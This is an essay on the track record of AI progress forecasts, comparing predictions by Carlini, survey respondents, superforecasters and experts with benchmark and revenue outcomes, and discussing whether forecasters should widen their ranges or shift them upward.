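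This figure is sensitive to the square root. If software progress must be 2.5 times as fast, her assumption implies a labour speedup of about 6 before the adjustment for harder ideas. The required speedup would be 4 if labour counted for two thirds of the input, and about 16 if it counted for one third. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12. However, people judge such speedups poorly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

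Anthropic's other figures measure activity more than results. The company reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code isn't the same as better research. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which would still leave people leading most of it. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might.

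The speed of the change surprised people who study it full-time. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is within the range from METR's benchmark analyses, but well below METR's central estimate of 2 times.

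## Should forecasters widen their ranges or expect faster progress?

In his essay of 13 March 2025, Carlini advised readers to keep wide error bars. He wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models did most or all economically useful thinking better than human experts, or if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either extreme.

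Many of the AI forecasts that have come due since then were too low. That suggests forecasters should instead keep their ranges as narrow as before and move them upwards.

### Why Carlini wanted wide error bars

Carlini started from his own mistake. In talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021, he had treated language models as toys with no practical use, and he kept that view even after Google's PaLM model could explain jokes. He had been fairly certain that a system trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Although he had expected too little progress, the lesson he drew was that forecasters should widen their ranges.

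Carlini's main argument is that nobody knows of a law that limits language models. Physics explains why a taller tower or a better balloon will never reach the Moon, but claims that language models can't cross some line are only assumptions. He asked sceptics to commit in advance to a line that would change their minds if a model crossed it. He offered four candidates and thought models had already partly crossed three, including learning a new task from a handful of examples. He thought the fourth, producing new knowledge, might hold, but models have since crossed it with the mathematical proofs of 2026. He still believed that something fundamental would eventually stop exponential growth, though he admitted he had no idea what.

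Carlini used two analogies from history. One is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers built from the previous one, so better chips help them make further improvements. Language models might similarly help improve later models. For example, DeepSeek made its r1 model by giving an existing model hard problems and training it further on the answers it got right.

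The space programme shows how growth can stop. NASA's share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. It then halved within about five years and never recovered, though anyone extrapolating from the mid-1960s might have expected a base on the Moon. Carlini saw the same reliance on money in AI, where the cost of the most expensive training run had risen from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions five years later.

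The analogies help readers imagine both futures, but readers can't use them to judge how likely either one is. Carlini gave no probability for either extreme, so nobody can score his forecast as he planned to score his readers'.

### The signs he named

Carlini expected that if AI was going to contribute to its own progress, a paper or product would show within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the current generation's outputs. This has happened, but it was a weak test because he thought r1 had already shown almost exactly this. METR's finding that AI now speeds up Anthropic's research is better evidence of the feedback he had in mind.

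If progress plateaued, Carlini expected to see more models like GPT-4.5, which cost far more than GPT-4 but seemed to him only slightly better, and perhaps a loss of funding. Some of this may have happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates, though with great uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. Models kept improving anyway, with the help of methods such as the reinforcement learning behind r1.

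AI companies also continued to bring in money. Carlini doubted that investors would provide hundreds of billions of dollars without clear benefits to society and to themselves. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) by July 2026, so customers evidently see some benefit.

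### A survey from the same weeks

The best comparison with the 2024 quiz is a survey that the website AI Digest opened five days later. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Like the quiz takers, they were volunteers who could skip questions, but they forecast only to the end of 2025. The research organization Epoch AI later published the results.

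| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
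| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents predicted benchmark scores well. They underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 points and on OSWorld by about 13, and overestimated those on SWE-bench Verified by 7. They were not typical members of the public, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

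Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, so this survey provides the hit rates that are missing for Carlini's readers. The rates ranged from 57.7% on revenue to 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Across all 906 valid intervals, the hit rate was about 77%, close to the 80% that calibration requires. At least 87% of the SWE-bench Verified intervals therefore contained the same value, while at most half did on Carlini's contest question.

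So volunteers don't always give narrow ranges when they forecast AI. The task was easier than Carlini's, though, because the deadline was only a year away and the organizers supplied recent figures. Only 111 to 149 people gave a valid interval on each question, and they may have been the more careful ones.

The median FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, so combining the two groups produced a median that was almost exactly right. It would have been hard to tell forecasters in advance how much faster progress to expect, since one announcement turned an underestimate into an overestimate.

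Revenue was the worst miss. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew to about 4.8 times its starting level.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about public concern, which they expected to rise much more than it did. People who underestimate how quickly AI's abilities or sales will grow can still overestimate how quickly it will affect everyone else.

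### Which way other forecasts erred

Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

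In August 2025, Carlini forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of the formal forecasts he reviews, three had results within his ranges and two were much too low. The errors arose partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

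AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

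Todd chose which forecasts to review, and much of his evidence comes from the same burst of progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament helps with both problems. It collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

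The same tournament shows why forecasters couldn't simply assume that technology moves faster than people expect, because its participants were far too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million, respectively.

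The first big miss on AI benchmarks came earlier still. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores for June 2022. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%. It rose to 50.3%. They also predicted 57% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where the result was 68%. But they slightly overestimated progress on recognizing images altered to fool the system.

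Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both fairly close to the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks him and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus as the best calibrated that year, while the forecasters he had paid again underestimated progress by the most, which suggests that some people, but not all, learn from a miss.

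### When experts seemed to get it right

The main counterexample is a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counts six milestones that came earlier than the researchers' median date and six that came later. By his count, their 90% intervals failed only once, because they were too sure that AI would soon beat people at Angry Birds.

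The intervals passed a fairly easy test. Grace asked experts for the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, so the span from the 10% year to the 90% year is strictly an 80% interval. By early 2023, the 90% year had passed for only three of the 32 milestones, so the other 29 could not yet have missed their intervals by arriving late. The dates were also medians across many experts, so they are little evidence of whether any one expert's range was wide enough.

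Levermore (2023) tested whether the experts should have expected faster progress. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Bringing every milestone forward by a factor of 1.2 would have worsened this to 0.24, and a factor of 1.5 to 0.29. Pushing the milestones back would also have worsened the score. Progress had been faster than expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics, so no single shift could have corrected both errors.

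Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and this time the experts did badly. Alexander counts nine milestones that arrived before the experts' median date, eight of them before the year by which the experts had given them a 10% chance. At least three had already happened when the experts answered. He suspects that people say "about six years" for any problem that sounds moderately hard, no matter when they are asked, which would have made their forecasts look good in 2016 but bad in 2022.

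People who expected very fast progress have made the opposite error and overestimated it. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project itself estimated that measurable progress through the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Its revenue forecast was slightly too low, though.

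### Moving a range or stretching it

If forecasters tend to underestimate progress, widening both ends of their ranges seems unhelpful. Extending the slow end captures no more outcomes and makes the forecast less informative. Similarly, someone who keeps arriving late for trains should leave earlier, rather than become less certain about when they will arrive.

The word "overconfident" can hide whether a forecaster's range was too narrow or too low. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, lists several things people mean by it, from giving a probability too far from 50% to sounding arrogant. Sometimes they only mean that a distribution "seems wrong in some way". He warns that this makes the criticism too easy, because every distribution gives a low probability to some outcomes. The warning mostly doesn't apply to Carlini's retrospective, since low overlap is specifically a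 problem of width. But if a forecaster's range was sensibly wide and 20 points too low, calling them overconfident doesn't explain how they were wrong about AI.

We can compare the remedies using the interval score. Suppose someone's 90% interval for Cybench had been 45–75%. This table gives the penalty for the actual result of 82% and for a hypothetical result of 50% in a slower year.

| Forecast | Range | Penalty if 82% | Penalty if 50% |
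|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45–75 | 170 | 30 |
| Moved up | 55–85 | 30 | 130 |
| Longer at the top | 45–85 | 40 | 40 |
| Wider at both ends | 35–85 | 50 | 50 |

Moving the range scores best if progress is fast, but badly if it isn't. If these were the only two outcomes, a forecaster would have to be more than 90% sure of fast progress for moving the range to beat lengthening its top. Widening both ends is always 10 points worse than lengthening the top. The bottom of the range was useless here anyway, because a US government institute had already measured a score of 45%, though AI Digest didn't know it at the time. A record score can't fall, so forecasters who want wide error bars on questions like this one should mostly lengthen the upper tail.

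Few people could have been 90% sure of fast progress when Carlini wrote. GPT-4.5 had just disappointed many people, and Todd couldn't tell which trend would hold. During 2025, even the AI Futures Project's forecasters pushed back their expected dates for powerful AI. A longer upper tail would have helped all these forecasters without requiring them to know which direction progress would take.

Wider ranges would not have caught every miss. The website that ran Steinhardt's 2021 contest limited how wide a forecast could be. Lifland complained about the limit, but he thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Forecasters already had a better reason to include a long tail. One reader pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, another language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

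Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in 2022, again in the tournament questions that ended in 2024 and 2025, and again in 2026. This repeated error matters more than one bad year, which would prove little because the answers to AI questions tend to move together. Superforecasters and anyone else who guessed too low each time should raise their forecasts of AI's measured abilities as well as lengthening the tail. The case for raising forecasts is weaker for people like AI Digest's respondents, whose benchmark forecasts were already about right, and there is little case for doing so on unemployment or public opinion.

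### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world are harder to correct because none has come true yet. In *Broad Timelines*, published by the research organization Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for very wide ranges. He says informed people disagree so much that anyone who gives a narrow range must think their equals have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly. His own 80% interval ran from three to 100 years. *Broad Timelines* also shows that Daniel Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* author known for expecting powerful AI soon, had an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all thinking tasks. He gave such AI about a 28% chance of arriving by the end of the current presidential term, in January 2029.

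Kokotajlo has since become much more confident. He now puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He defines an intelligence explosion as AI improving itself until it is more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software would be enough to fit years of AI progress into months. In the scenario they debated, AI systems use a roughly fixed supply of chips and data much more efficiently. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that these gains would keep building on each other for long. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate AI research completely in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

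Both forecasts follow Carlini's advice, since neither man rules out either future. A forecaster has no range to widen on a yes/no question, and moving towards 50% would mean that Erdil expects faster progress and Kokotajlo expects slower progress. The outcome won't be strong evidence for either man's view. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, an explosion before 2029 would favour his view over Erdil's by a factor of 2.5, and its absence would favour Erdil's by a factor of only 1.6. Both men told Patel that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that even Erdil's 20% is high enough for governments to need a plan.
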